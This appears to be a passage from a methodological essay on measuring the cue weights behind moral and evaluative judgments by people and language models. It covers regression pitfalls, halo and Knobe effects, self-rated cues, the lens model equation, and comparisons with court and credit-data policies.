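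Some evidence suggests that raw weights stay stable when the correlations between cues change. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* captured the policies of 14 people under three patterns of cue intercorrelation. The raw weights did not change significantly, but the standardized weights and the simple correlations did. This pattern is expected if people add up cues. With only 14 people, the study could have missed modest changes in the raw weights, but it did detect changes in the other measures.

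### Crossing the cues

The most direct remedy is to write cases in which the cues vary independently. *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome* asked people to rate how permissible acts were, with two kinds of intention and two kinds of outcome. Higher ratings mean more permissible.

| | No harm results | Harm results |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral intention | 5.86 | 3.48 |
| Harmful intention | 2.32 | 1.29 |

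If natural cases included only people who mean no harm and do none, and people who mean harm and do it, a researcher would see a 4.57-point difference in ratings but could not divide it between intention and outcome. The experiment also included cases where only the intention or only the outcome was harmful, so the two effects can be separated. A harmful intention lowered the rating by 3.54 points when no one was hurt and by 2.19 when someone was. A harmful outcome lowered it by 2.38 points after a neutral intention and by 1.03 after a harmful one. Intention therefore had the larger effect in this experiment, and the effect of each cue depended on the other.

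Crossing two cues separates them from each other, but they can still vary with other features of the scenarios. In one story from *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms*, Matilda sees a child about to dive into a swimming pool and says nothing. The researchers independently varied whether Matilda believed the child was in danger and whether the child got hurt. But the severity of the injury varied freely across scenarios, from mild to fatal. These stories can give a clean estimate of the effect of belief but not of severity, because scenarios with fatal injuries differ from the others in many other ways.

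Such uncontrolled differences may explain why earlier experiments found that intent plays a different role in judgments of harmful acts than in judgments of impure ones. Some psychologists took this finding as evidence that the mind handles the two domains separately. Studies with supposedly better controlled stories found a smaller difference or none. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) tests whether the original effect came from other differences between the harmful and the impure stories. Screening the stories helps somewhat. For *Which Matters More*, researchers tested eight scenarios on 217 people before using them to compare intention with outcome.

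Crossing the cues also produces odd cases, such as a neighbor who plans for weeks to scratch a car. A judge may suspect that the neighbor meant to do something worse and was interrupted, and would then be judging a different act from the one the researcher had in mind. Crossing makes it easier to separate the cues' weights, but those weights partly describe how the judge handles situations that rarely occur. Recruiters, for example, used cues differently when they judged tidy profiles instead of résumés.

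### Sampling real cases

Brunswik preferred to leave the cues as they occur in the world, an approach called *representative design*. In one of his studies, described in the Brunswik Society's *Clinical Judgement Analysis* (2002), someone followed a student around campus and stopped her at various times to have her estimate the size and distance of whatever she was looking at. Her estimates were then compared with the actual measurements.

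The argument for this approach is that judges learn their policies in a particular environment. If harm and intent nearly always go together there, a judge can rely on only one of them. Stories that separate the two would then show how the judge responds when this habit fails, which may not be what the researcher wants to know.

Even real cases may not represent what a judge normally sees. At the meeting described in the Brunswik Society's report, Ylva Skånér presented a study that turned real heart patients' records into written cases, but these patients were not necessarily typical of those any individual doctor treats. In a study of chest pain, a University College London group spread the patients' ages evenly and made age independent of the other cues, although most such patients are elderly. This let them measure the effect of age, but the resulting mix of patients was unlike what any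 doctor ordinarily sees. For a language model, it's even less clear which cases are ordinary, since the same model may judge Reddit posts for one user and loan applications for another.

Recording the right cues also matters more with real cases. Suppose a judge responds to the number of victims, but the researcher has coded only harm. In crossed stories where the number of victims varies independently, omitting it adds unexplained variation but doesn't bias the weight of harm. In real cases, where serious harms have more victims, the weight of harm includes part of the effect of the number of victims. Weller and Barkett acknowledge that a different set of cues could have changed the policies they measured.

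### Penalizing large weights

Researchers who already have a set of cases with correlated cues often use ridge regression, as Weller and Barkett did. Ridge regression minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty, which is a chosen number times the sum of the squared weights. Splitting a weight of 1 evenly between two cues reduces that sum from 1 to 0.5. Ridge regression therefore tends to divide the weight between correlated cues, whether or not the judge uses both.

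If a judge's ratings depend only on harm, with no random variation, and harm and intent correlate at .9 in the sample, ordinary regression gives harm a weight of 1 and intent a weight of 0. Ridge regression gives weights of .73 and .23 with a penalty of 0.1, and .37 and .28 with a penalty of 1. In each case the predictions correlate above .98 with the judgments, so these correlations are little help in deciding which weights are right.

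The ridge weights are more stable. A penalty of 0.1 reduces the standard error from 2.3 times its value for uncorrelated cues to about 1.2 times. But the weights are stable around the wrong values, so a researcher who repeated this study with new cases would keep finding that the judge cares about intent. Sharma and colleagues point out that the pattern of weights can change drastically with the penalty even when predictions barely change, and that a very large penalty reproduces the pattern of the simple correlations.

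Ridge regression doesn't guarantee consistent results either. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) used simulated managers' scores on moral foundations, such as harm, to predict how acceptable the managers found it to sacrifice some people to save others. Across five runs, the weight of the harm score was negative in two and positive in three, under both ordinary and ridge regression. All of these weights were small, so these runs don't establish the direction of the effect.

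### Dividing up the explained variance

Another approach is to give each cue a share of R². The simplest method is to remove a cue and see how much R² falls, but this understates the importance of correlated cues. If a judge adds harm and intent with equal weights and the two cues correlate at .9, removing either one lowers R² only from 1 to .95. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) shows why this kind of measure makes a cue look unimportant when other cues carry the same information, however strong its effect in the original equation.

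Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, favors methods that add the cues to the regression one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each cue raises R². *Dominance analysis* uses these averages, which are also the *Shapley values* that game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. The averages are never negative and add up to R².

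For the judge who rates only harm, adding harm to the regression first explains all the variance in the ratings and leaves none for intent to explain. Adding intent first explains 81 percent, and harm then explains the other 19 percent. Averaging the two orders credits harm with 59.5 percent and intent with 40.5 percent, even though the judge ignores intent.

Grömping defends giving unused cues a share for some causal questions. Suppose that people who intend harm do more of it, and that the judge looks only at the harm. Intent then affects the verdict indirectly, through the harm, so calling it irrelevant would be misleading. The same regression would also fit a world in which intent had no such influence, so Grömping thinks it unreasonable to insist on a share of zero. This is a fair argument about what leads to harsh verdicts, but a judge's policy concerns what the judge does with the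 harm and intent in a given case, so a cue that the judge ignores should get no share in it.

Barry Feldman's alternative method averages the orders with unequal weights, chosen so that a cue with a regression weight of zero gets no share. It would correctly give intent no share here, but it would give the photographs in the assault example a third of the explained variance, because their regression weight isn't zero.

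### The range of a cue

A cue's share of the variance also depends on how much the cue varies. In the car stories, harm's share fell when the researcher kept only middling levels of harm. Standardized weights also depend on how much cues vary. If the standard deviation of intent falls from 1.4 to 0.7 because nearly all the acts in a sample are deliberate, the effect of one standard deviation of intent falls from 5.6 points to 2.8, even though the judge's rule is the same. The narrower range also doubles the standard error of the raw weight. If intent also has a correlation of .9 with harm, the standard error is about 4.6 times what it would be with the wider range and no correlation.

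A researcher who wants to claim that harm matters more than intent should therefore state the range over which each one varied, so that readers can judge whether the comparison is fair. In the car stories, for example, going from a scratch to a wrecked car adds 24 points, and going from an accident to an act planned for weeks adds 16.

### What a moral weight means

The table applies the main measures to two judges whose policies are known. One bases its ratings only on harm, which correlates .9 with intent. The other is the judge of assaults, who never saw the photographs.

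| Measure | Harm / intent | Coder's harm rating / photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the judgments | 1 / .90 | .40 / 0 |
| Ordinary weight | 1 / 0 | .80 / −.57 |
| Ridge weight (penalty 0.1) | .73 / .23 | .62 / −.40 |
| Hoffman's relative weight | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Share of R², averaged over orders | 59.5% / 40.5% | 75% / 25% |

Only Hoffman's measure gives zero to the unused cue in both cases, but it would also give zero to provocation, which the judge of the fights does use.

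If the cues are crossed, a raw weight for harm is the average number of points by which the verdict changes across those stories when only the harm changes. An intervention claim requires a weight with this meaning. A raw weight from real cases has it only if the equation has the right form and includes the cues that go along with harm and affect the verdict. Otherwise, the weight reflects harm together with the cues that usually accompany it, which may be enough to predict verdicts on similar cases. A ridge weight depends on the penalty as well as the judge, and a share of R² describes how much of the variation in one sample goes with a cue. Neither measures how the verdict would change if the harm were greater.

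## What changes when the model rates the cues itself?

The weights also depend on who rates the cues. When a language model both rates the cues and gives the verdicts, its rating of an actor's intent may be a reason for its verdict or a consequence of it.

The model's own ratings are useful because they describe the case as the model interprets it, as do the act scores in Zhang and colleagues' study. If a researcher writes a story about a neighbor who accidentally backs into a parked car the day after an argument, the model may interpret the collision as revenge. Its own intent rating of 5 can then explain a harsh verdict that the researcher's rating of 1 can't.

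Psychological theories of blame also make self-rated cues seem natural. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes several theories in which people assign blame by assessing who caused an outcome, what that person intended and could control, and whether there were excuses. The paper does not assume that language models work this way, but if they did, their ratings of causation, intent and control would be ideal cues.

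### Three causes of one equation

Suppose a model's standardized ratings of harm and wrongness correlate at .8. This could happen in at least three ways.

- **From cue to verdict.** The model works out the harm, and its verdict is .8 × harm plus some unrelated variation.
- **From verdict to cue.** The model first reaches a verdict, perhaps because the actor was rude, and its harm rating is .8 × wrongness plus some unrelated variation.
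- **A general impression behind both.** The model forms an overall impression of the actor. Each rating is .894 × that impression plus its own variation, which gives a correlation of .894 × .894, or .8.

Regression gives harm a weight of .8, with an R² of .64, in all three situations, so the prediction claim is true in each. However, only the model that derives its verdict from the harm would become harsher if it rated the harm as greater and nothing else changed. In the other two situations, the harm rating is a by-product, so changing it would not change the verdict.

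With two cues, the weights can even suggest priorities that the model doesn't have. Suppose a model reaches its verdict first and then rates harm and intent to match. The harm ratings have a correlation of .8 with the verdict, and the intent ratings have a correlation of .6. Regression gives harm a weight of .67 and intent a weight of .28, with an R² of .70. A researcher would report that harm counts more than twice as much as intent, although the model used neither rating to reach its verdict.

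### The chairman who did not care

The best-known evidence that moral considerations can change a cue rating comes from Joshua Knobe's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003). Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story. In one, the chairman of a company hears that a new program will make money but also harm the environment. He says he doesn't care at all about the harm, and approves the program to make money. The other version replaces "harm" with "help". Of the people who read the "harm" version, 82 percent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 percent of those who read the "help" version said he had helped it intentionally.

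A second experiment, with 42 people, replaced the chairman with a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When his order moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77 percent said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 30 percent said he had done so intentionally.

Across both experiments, people gave the actor a lot of blame for bad side effects (4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6) and little praise for good ones (1.4). The amount of blame or praise correlated at .53 with whether they called the side effect intentional, so an equation with intent as its only cue would account for about 28 percent of the variance. Yet the actor had the same goal and the same indifference in both versions of each story, which differed only in the side effect.

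Knobe suggested that the difference in blame may explain the difference in judgments of intent, which would mean that the verdict influences the cue. The experiments don't establish this, because Knobe varied the side effect and not the blame. *The Knobe Effect* lists replications across many stories, several cultures and different ages, but psychologists and philosophers still disagree about the explanation. The ordinary concept of acting intentionally may have a moral component, in which case people apply it correctly when they call the harm intentional. Either way, a researcher who uses people's intent ratings as a cue in policy capturing will credit intent with part of the effect of harm.

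Language models do not always share the human pattern. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5, given the chairman story, assigned "a lot of blame" for the harm in every run and "a lot of praise" for the help in 516 of 520 runs, whereas people had given the chairman very little praise.

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They asked small Llama, Mistral and Gemma models to rate how intentional the side effects in 80 stories were, from 0 to 10. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The versions fine-tuned to follow instructions rated bad side effects as more intentional than good ones, while the pretrained versions hardly distinguished between them. The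 pretrained versions may simply have been worse at answering such questions. But researchers normally ask instruction-tuned models for cue ratings, and these models' intent ratings partly reflected how bad the outcome was.

### The likable teacher

An overall impression of a person can also affect ratings of that person's separate traits. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to Edward Thorndike in 1920. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, argued that correlations between ratings can't demonstrate it. If people rate pleasant acquaintances as better looking, pleasant people may really be better looking on average. The same problem arises when ratings of harm and intent are correlated.

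Nisbett and Wilson therefore showed 118 students one of two interviews with a Belgian teacher who spoke English with a strong accent. He was warm and respectful toward students in one version and cold and distrustful in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. His mannerisms and accent also got worse ratings in the cold version. Another 34 students watched the interviews without sound and rated his appearance and mannerisms about the same in both, so neither had visibly changed.

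The students who saw the cold version got the direction of influence backwards. They said the teacher's looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, and denied that disliking him had affected their ratings of those traits. A regression of their liking on their trait ratings would have supported their mistaken account.

Some language models show similar effects even when the cue is unrelated to morality. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that the morality of what a sentence describes affected some models' ratings of its grammar. The sentence's emotional tone did not explain this effect, but it may have contributed to a similar effect on ratings of economic value in 8 of 19 models.

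In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured halo in 12 language models that scored 977 Portuguese school essays on five skills. Halo here was the correlation that remained between a model's five scores after a statistical adjustment for differences in essay quality. Halo averaged .26 when one request asked for all five scores. In a further test with six of the cheaper models, requesting each score separately lowered the median from .31 to .16, and halo fell in five of the six models.

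Trained human graders may show at least as much halo as language models. In an additional comparison on English essays, no model showed more halo than the more affected of two human graders. Sunkavalli considers the comparison with humans unresolved because the measure changes greatly with the statistical adjustment. The effect of separate requests is easier to trust because the same models scored the same essays.

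Ratings of harm and wrongness can also stay correlated while something else influences the verdict. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had Qwen3 rate the harm and wrongness in a set of moral stories, and the two ratings were positively correlated. When the researchers induced disgust in the model, its condemnation generally increased, but the correlation remained. An equation with harm as its only cue would not have shown that disgust made the verdicts harsher.

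### JudgeProfile

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected self-rated cues on a much larger scale. It asked 21 language models which of two responses to the same prompt was better, for 50,013 pairs of responses. In separate requests, it asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and factual accuracy. It asked every attribute question twice, with the responses in both orders, for a total of 182.7 million requests. The verdicts are about the quality of answers rather than morality, but the design can be used to check how far cue ratings follow verdicts.

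Models that chose different winners mostly agreed about the attributes, which suggests that their verdicts did not dictate their attribute ratings. Cao and colleagues set aside two small models that tended to pick whichever response came second. Among the other 19, pairs of models that chose different winners agreed on 85.9 percent of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9 percent when they chose the same winner. For example, the models split 8 to 11 over two answers to a question about home workouts. All 19 rated the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated the first more insightful.

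The average hides large differences between attributes, shown here for all 21 models.

| Attribute | Agreement, same winner | Agreement, different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Clarity | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 91.9% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% |

Models can agree about which response is more verbose even when they prefer different ones, because length is easy to see. Their agreement about correctness falls sharply when they choose different winners. Each model may tend to rate a response as correct because it prefers that response, or the models may choose different winners because they disagree about which answer is correct. These figures fit both explanations. In moral cases, the damage to a car is probably more like verbosity, and the owner's cruelty or recklessness more like correctness.

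The 85.9 percent figure also leaves out most of the data. It covers only attribute comparisons in which each model gave the same answer in both orders. In cases where the models chose different winners, 22 percent of comparisons met that condition. With only one order, agreement about attributes in these cases was 69.5 percent. Across all cases, again with one order, the models agreed about attributes no more often than about winners (76.5 and 76.7 percent). The consensus is therefore limited to fairly clear comparisons, where a verdict probably also has the least room to influence the rating.

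Cao and colleagues then used logistic regression to predict each model's choices from its own attribute ratings. Each model's weights were highly reproducible, with a reliability between .911 and .986 across two halves of the data. The weights of different models correlated at only .609 on average. If all the models had shared the same weights, estimation error would have lowered the average correlation only to about .94, so the models did weight the attributes differently.

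These differences could have come from the models' different attribute ratings. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's own ratings with the majority rating of the 19 models and refitted the equations. The weights still differed, with an average correlation of .575. The equations' accuracy in predicting the models' choices barely changed, from .822 to .820.

This second fit is also the study's best evidence against reverse causation. A model's verdict can't have produced ratings that came mostly from 18 other models, yet those ratings predicted the verdict almost equally well. A shared impression remains possible, because two models usually preferred the same response, and that preference may have influenced both models' ratings.

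Some individual weights did change considerably. On a scale where a model's 87 weights have an average size of 1, the mean weight of harmfulness was −5.7 with the models' own ratings and −2.5 with the majority ratings. We would expect this difference if models called a response harmful partly because they had rejected it, but also if each model's judgments depended on its own assessment of harm, which sometimes differed from the majority's.

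Another result suggests that the attribute ratings contained information beyond the models' verdicts. Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to the preferred responses recorded in the datasets, most of which reflected human preferences, and applied them to each model's existing attribute ratings. This raised average agreement with the recorded preferences from 66.5 to 72.0 percent. Ratings that only repeated a model's verdicts could not have improved on them so consistently. One unusual dataset accounted for part of the gain, but the average gain without it was still 4 percentage points.

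The researchers write that the weights "describe the judge's behavior, not its internal computation" and that models may not combine attributes linearly. Even when two models agreed on at least 20 attributes and had no recorded disagreement on any other, they chose different winners 14.5 percent of the time. Different weights could explain this, but so could random variation or qualities that the 87 attributes don't cover.

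### Better choices with worse weights

Cao and colleagues also tried to change four models' choices with a *rubric*, a list of criteria in the prompt. For each dataset, they fitted target weights to the recorded preferences and wrote a rubric from the six attributes with the largest weights. They then fitted weights to each model's new choices and compared these weights with the target, using a similarity score on which 100 is a perfect match.

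All four models agreed more often with the recorded preferences, and the weights of three also moved closer to the target. But for Qwen3.5-4B, agreement rose from 63.8 to 66.8 percent while the similarity of its weights to the target fell from 58.9 to 54.2. A researcher who saw only the agreement figures could easily have concluded that the model had adopted the target's priorities.

Qwen's priorities may not have moved away from the target either. The researchers calculated its new weights from attribute ratings that it had given without the rubric. If the rubric made Qwen check facts more carefully, the rubric may have changed which response Qwen considered accurate, and the old ratings would misrepresent what it was weighing. The old ratings did predict the new choices less well in all four models. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to collect the attribute ratings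 again with the rubric in place.

### When a cue rating is inaccurate

Even when the verdict doesn't influence the ratings, a regression on them can give weight to a cue that the judge ignores. Suppose a judge condemns acts only for the actor's intent, and intent and harm correlate at .7 across the cases. The harm ratings are perfect because the damage is obvious. Intent is harder to infer, and its ratings have a reliability of .6, so 40 percent of their variance is random error.

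The intent ratings then have a correlation of √.6, or .775, with the verdicts. Harm has a correlation of .7 with the verdicts, because it goes with intent. The correlation between the intent ratings and harm is .7 × .775, or .542. The formula for two cues gives:

weight of intent = (.775 − .700 × .542) / (1 − .542²) = .56

weight of harm = (.700 − .775 × .542) / (1 − .542²) = .40

The correct weights are 1 for intent and 0 for harm. Harm gets a nonzero weight because it carries some of the information about intent that the intent ratings have lost. The equation's R² of .71 looks respectable even though the weights are wrong. Collecting more cases would make the estimated weights more precise but wouldn't correct them.

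A researcher who knows the reliability can correct for attenuation, as Hoffman did, by dividing both correlations that involve the intent ratings by .775. The correlations become 1 and .7, and the formula gives weights of 1 and 0. Averaging several ratings also helps if their errors are independent. With five ratings per case, the reliability rises to .88 and the weights become .84 and .15.

A language model's errors are often not independent. If a model makes the same error every time it rates a story, its ratings will look perfectly reliable. In Sunkavalli's study, the cheaper models' repeated scores had a reliability of .90 to 1.00 with random sampling switched off. Yet the 12 models' scores correlated at only about .5 with the human scores, which contained errors of their own.

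Changing how a question is presented can reveal errors that repeating it does not. In *JudgeProfile*, consistency between the two presentation orders ranged from 63 percent for originality of phrasing to 83 percent for harmfulness. A model's answer about a cue is therefore an imperfect measure even of how the model itself represents the case. Weight will tend to shift from cues the model rates inconsistently to correlated cues it rates consistently.

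### Keeping the verdict out of the ratings

The simplest safeguard is to ask for the verdict and each cue rating in separate conversations. In a shared conversation, a model that gives its verdict first can adjust its ratings to match. If it rates the cues first, it may base its verdict on cues it would otherwise have ignored. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has models judge one criterion at a time in its main experiments, partly to avoid halo effects.

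Separate conversations only partly blind the model, because it reads the whole story each time and can form the same impression again. *BayesBench* (2026) tries to prevent this by instructing the rater to consider each aspect of a moral story in isolation and warning that a background fact can be neutral even if the narrator is clearly in the wrong. But the rater still knows the rest of the story. It also has to say whether the aspect would push a judge toward blaming the narrator, so each rating is itself a small moral judgment.

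Withholding the information that could influence the rating is safer. A researcher could ask the rater to judge the neighbor's intent from a version of the car story that leaves out the damage. For Knobe's chairman, the rater would learn about his plans and his indifference, but not whether the side effect was good or bad. This works only if the rater can understand the cue without the withheld information, and sometimes the damage is the best evidence of intent.

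A model's moral verdict is less likely to affect its rating of an observable cue, such as the driver's four beers, than its rating of a perceived one, such as recklessness. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) had language models describe moral stories with yes-or-no features that were meant to be non-evaluative. However, the models derived the features from groups of stories that people had judged similarly, so people's verdicts helped determine which cues the researchers used. In the researchers' example, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn at night, and 59 percent of participants approved. The features for this story include "Armed attacker". If that refers to the stranger, the feature adds an excuse for the shooting that the story does not contain.

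A researcher can also have another model rate the cues. The judge's verdict then cannot affect the ratings, but the other model may understand some cases differently from the judge, and models with similar training may share the same general impression. Fitting the equation with each set of ratings, as Cao and colleagues did, lets the researcher compare the weights. If a cue gets a large weight only with the judge's own ratings, the researcher should change that cue in the text of the case and check whether the verdict changes before treating the weight as evidence of what the judge values.

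## How can two policies be compared when there is no agreed right answer?

If a judgment has a known right answer, a researcher can tell whether a judge is mistaken or merely disagrees with other judges. In pilot work, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Each model attributed at most 16 percent of the AI-written messages to an AI, although two of the four had written those messages. These answers were wrong. A researcher can't mark a wrongness rating of 7 as right or wrong, but can still put another standard on the left side of the lens and measure how closely a judge agrees with it.

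### Stand-ins for the right answer

Researchers were comparing human judges' decisions with those of another judge or with a guideline long before language models. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, list a study that compared 13 physicians' ratings of heart failure with another physician's and found a correlation of .62. Another study compared 40 family doctors' decisions about antidepressants with an expert guideline and found a correlation of .53. These correlations measure agreement, so a doctor who correctly departed from the guideline would score lower.

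For moral judgments, the average rating that people give can stand in for a right answer. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, had 727 Americans rate 144 short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Four language models' ratings correlated .93 to .97 with the human averages. Individuals are much harder to match. When Llama 3.3 was given the age, religion and other details of particular people from 32 countries and answered 36 questions about family values as those people, its answers correlated only .28 with theirs.

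A correlation also doesn't measure whether two sets of ratings are similar in size. A judge whose ratings were always half as severe as people's would have a correlation of 1 with them. GPT-5 had the highest correlation with the human averages, but Qwen3-32B's ratings were closer to them, with a mean squared error of 0.57 compared with GPT-5's 1.00.

An institution's past decisions can also serve as the standard, as in Weller and Barkett's study of the European Court of Human Rights. If the standard is another language model, a researcher can repeat every case with both models to measure their inconsistency, but two models with similar training may agree because they share the same mistakes.

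### The lens model equation

The lens model equation splits the agreement between a judge and a standard into a part that weighted sums of the cues account for and a part that they miss. The researcher fits one equation to the standard and another to the judge, using the same cues and the same cases. Then:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Here r is the correlation between the judgments and the standard. The other terms match those for Goldberg's clinicians, with the standard in place of the diagnoses. Re measures how well one equation fits the standard, and Rs measures how well the other fits the judgments. G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, and C is the correlation between their errors.

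Suppose the standard is people's average wrongness ratings and the judge is a language model, with G = .95, Re = .8, Rs = .9 and C = .1. The equation gives:

r = .95 × .8 × .9 + .1 × .6 × .436 = .684 + .026 = .71

The two equations give nearly the same predictions, so the r of .71 is not a sign that the model's priorities differ much from people's. Even a G of 1 would raise r only to about .75. Most of the disagreement comes from whatever the weighted sums leave out on each side, including inconsistency.

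The equation follows from algebra and requires no assumption about how anyone judges. Ordinary regression splits each set of judgments into predictions and errors, and the errors are uncorrelated with every cue and therefore with both equations' predictions. So the two sets of judgments can correlate only if their predictions correlate or their errors do. If both sets of judgments have a standard deviation of 1, their predictions have standard deviations of Re and Rs, and their errors have standard deviations of √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²). Multiplying each pair of standard deviations by the corresponding correlation gives the equation's two terms.

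The derivation does not require the standard to be correct, so the equation works equally well for comparing two judges. It is not exact with ridge or logistic regression.

### Agreement outside the equations

As with Goldberg's clinicians, a clearly positive C means that something in the cases moves both sides in the same direction and neither equation includes it.

Suppose two judges both rate the 25 car stories by multiplying harm by intent. A weighted sum fits each judge with an R² of .90, so Re and Rs are both .949. The judges always agree, so G and C are both 1, and the equation gives .90 + .10 = 1. The .10 comes from stories such as the car wrecked purely by accident, which both judges rate 4 points lower than the weighted sum predicts.

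A cue missing from the researcher's list has the same effect. If both judges are harsher when the car's owner is poor, and nobody has coded the owner's wealth, the errors of the two equations will be correlated. Inaccurate cue ratings can also raise C, because both judges look too harsh when a coder underrates the harm in a story. A researcher can't tell these explanations apart from C alone, but can look for cases where both equations err in the same direction, add a new cue or a product of two cues, and see whether C falls.

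C is easy to overlook because it adds little to r when the equations fit well. In the example with people and a language model, raising C from .1 to 1 would raise r from .71 to only .95. A C of .1 may also be due to chance when there are few cases. Its standard error is about .1 with 100 cases and about .03 with 1,000.

### Five decades of human judges

Karelaia and Hogarth's 2008 meta-analysis covered 249 judgment tasks from 86 papers. Their 2007 working version, with 259 tasks, gives averages of .81 for G and .79 for Re, close to the .80 for Rs. So people's weighted sums matched the tasks fairly well, but imperfect consistency made their judgments a good deal less accurate. G was .71 in tasks with more than three cues and .88 in simpler ones.

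The predictability of a task (Re) was almost unrelated to how well people's policies matched it or how consistently they applied them. Two judges with equally good policies can therefore differ widely in accuracy because one has a less predictable task. Similarly, a language model's agreement with a court can differ from its agreement with a bank because one institution's decisions are less predictable.

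C averaged .17 for experts and .03 for novices. It was .13 when judges had to find the cues in the material themselves, and .03 when the researcher supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that judges who found their own cues also used information that the researchers had not included. A language model that reads a moral story in prose must also find its own cues, so its C could well exceed the overall average of .05.

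These averages can't serve as a benchmark for moral judgments because Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies that used other people's judgments as the standard. The judgments of two people who read the same story may depend on far more of the same unlisted cues than a forecast and the actual weather do.

The meta-analysis also compared ways of teaching people a task. Telling them how the cues related to the outcome helped. There was no evidence that they learned from being told the right answer after each case, or from being told how they had weighted the cues.

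### A court's policy

Weller and Barkett tried similar lessons on language models. Their method, called CALM (Contextualized Alignment Lens Model), fits one set of weights to an institution's decisions and another to a model's, and compares the two by *cosine similarity*:

cosine = sum of (a × b) / (√(sum of a²) × √(sum of b²))

Here a and b are the two judges' weights for the same cue, and the sums run over all cues. If one judge gives harm a weight of 6 and intent a weight of 4, and the other gives harm 4 and intent 6, the cosine is (24 + 24) / 52, or .92. A cosine of 1 means the weights have the same proportions, and −1 means they are exactly opposed.

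Half of the 1,000 court decisions had found a violation of the right to a fair trial. Without guidance, the ten models' cosines with the court ranged from −.211 to .844. Grok 4.1 Fast (.842), Qwen 3.6 Plus (.750) and Gemma 4 (.710) were near the top, while Mistral Large (.083) and DeepSeek-v3.2 (.062) were close to zero. Neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted how the models ranked.

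The researchers then told the models which cues were strong, moderate or weak indicators in the court's past decisions. Eight of the ten models moved closer to the court, and the change was significant for MiniMax M2.7, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano.

| Model | Without guidance | Told the court's weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | .844 | .889 |
| GPT-5.4 | .824 | .869 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | .592 | .768 |
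| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −.057 | .625 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −.211 | .695 |

In another condition, the researchers showed each model how its own weights differed from the court's and told it to correct itself. This worked less reliably. Six of the ten models moved toward the court, and Claude Haiku gained .755, but Grok lost .346.

Models with weights more similar to the court's also agreed with more of its decisions. Across all models and conditions, cosine and accuracy correlated at .85. Weller and Barkett treat this as a finding about the court, but we would expect something like it from the lens model equation. The court's Re is the same for every model, so if the models' own equations fit about equally well, agreement has to rise with G.

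The court's weights call for caution for two reasons. First, GPT-5.4-mini coded the cues and also scored highest. Coding the cues may have helped it, although Grok scored almost as high without coding them. Second, the court's equation gave a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen non-violation only 71 percent of the time, so the policy that the models were supposed to match left out much of what influenced the court's decisions.

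### A bank's policy

The results were much worse for the German loan applicants. Weller and Barkett evaluated five models on 600 cases, half good risks and half bad. The cosines ranged from −.25 to .06, and the models classified 44 to 54 percent of cases correctly, compared with 71.5 percent for the equation fitted to the dataset's labels. Telling the models the dataset's weights raised all five cosines, but by at most .24, and none exceeded .21. Grok's approval rate rose from 37.5 to 99.5 percent after it was told that it approved too few applicants compared with a historical rate of 70 percent.

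Weller and Barkett measured the share of a judge's weights that fell on each attribute. Among attributes protected by anti-discrimination law, foreign-worker status had a share of .13 in the equation for the dataset, and a variable combining sex and marital status had .16, about as much as housing or property. The models' average shares were .11 and .08, respectively.

When the researchers told the models the dataset's weights, the checking account's average share rose from .18 to .35, and the loan duration's rose from .06 to .18. The share of foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models, for example from .12 to .02 in GPT-5.4-mini, and stayed at .08 in Grok. The average share of sex and marital status hardly changed. So the models adopted the financial part of the policy but not the part about protected attributes.

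Weller and Barkett suggest that the models may have learned that nationality and sex shouldn't affect credit decisions, but they can't rule out that the models are generally unable to adopt an unfamiliar policy. Part of the drop from .12 to .02 is arithmetic, because a cue's share falls when other cues gain weight, even if its own weight stays the same. That probably doesn't explain all of it.

More seriously, the dataset doesn't contain a bank's judgments. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, the loans date from 1973 to 1975, and "good" or "bad" records whether the borrower complied with the contract. The weights therefore describe which borrowers repaid. They belong to the left half of an ordinary lens model and can't show that loan officers discriminated. The 70 percent that Grok was told to match wasn't an approval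 rate either, because every case was a loan the bank had made, and the sample deliberately and heavily overrepresented bad loans.

According to the corrected version, the widely used file, which Weller and Barkett cite, also has "severe errors in the coding information". Single men share a code with women who were not single, so that variable cannot be used to determine a borrower's sex. If the case descriptions used the wrong labels, this could explain some of the models' poor results. The different treatment of financial and protected attributes is still worth studying, but with data that record an institution's decisions.

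### Stated weights and "ground truth"

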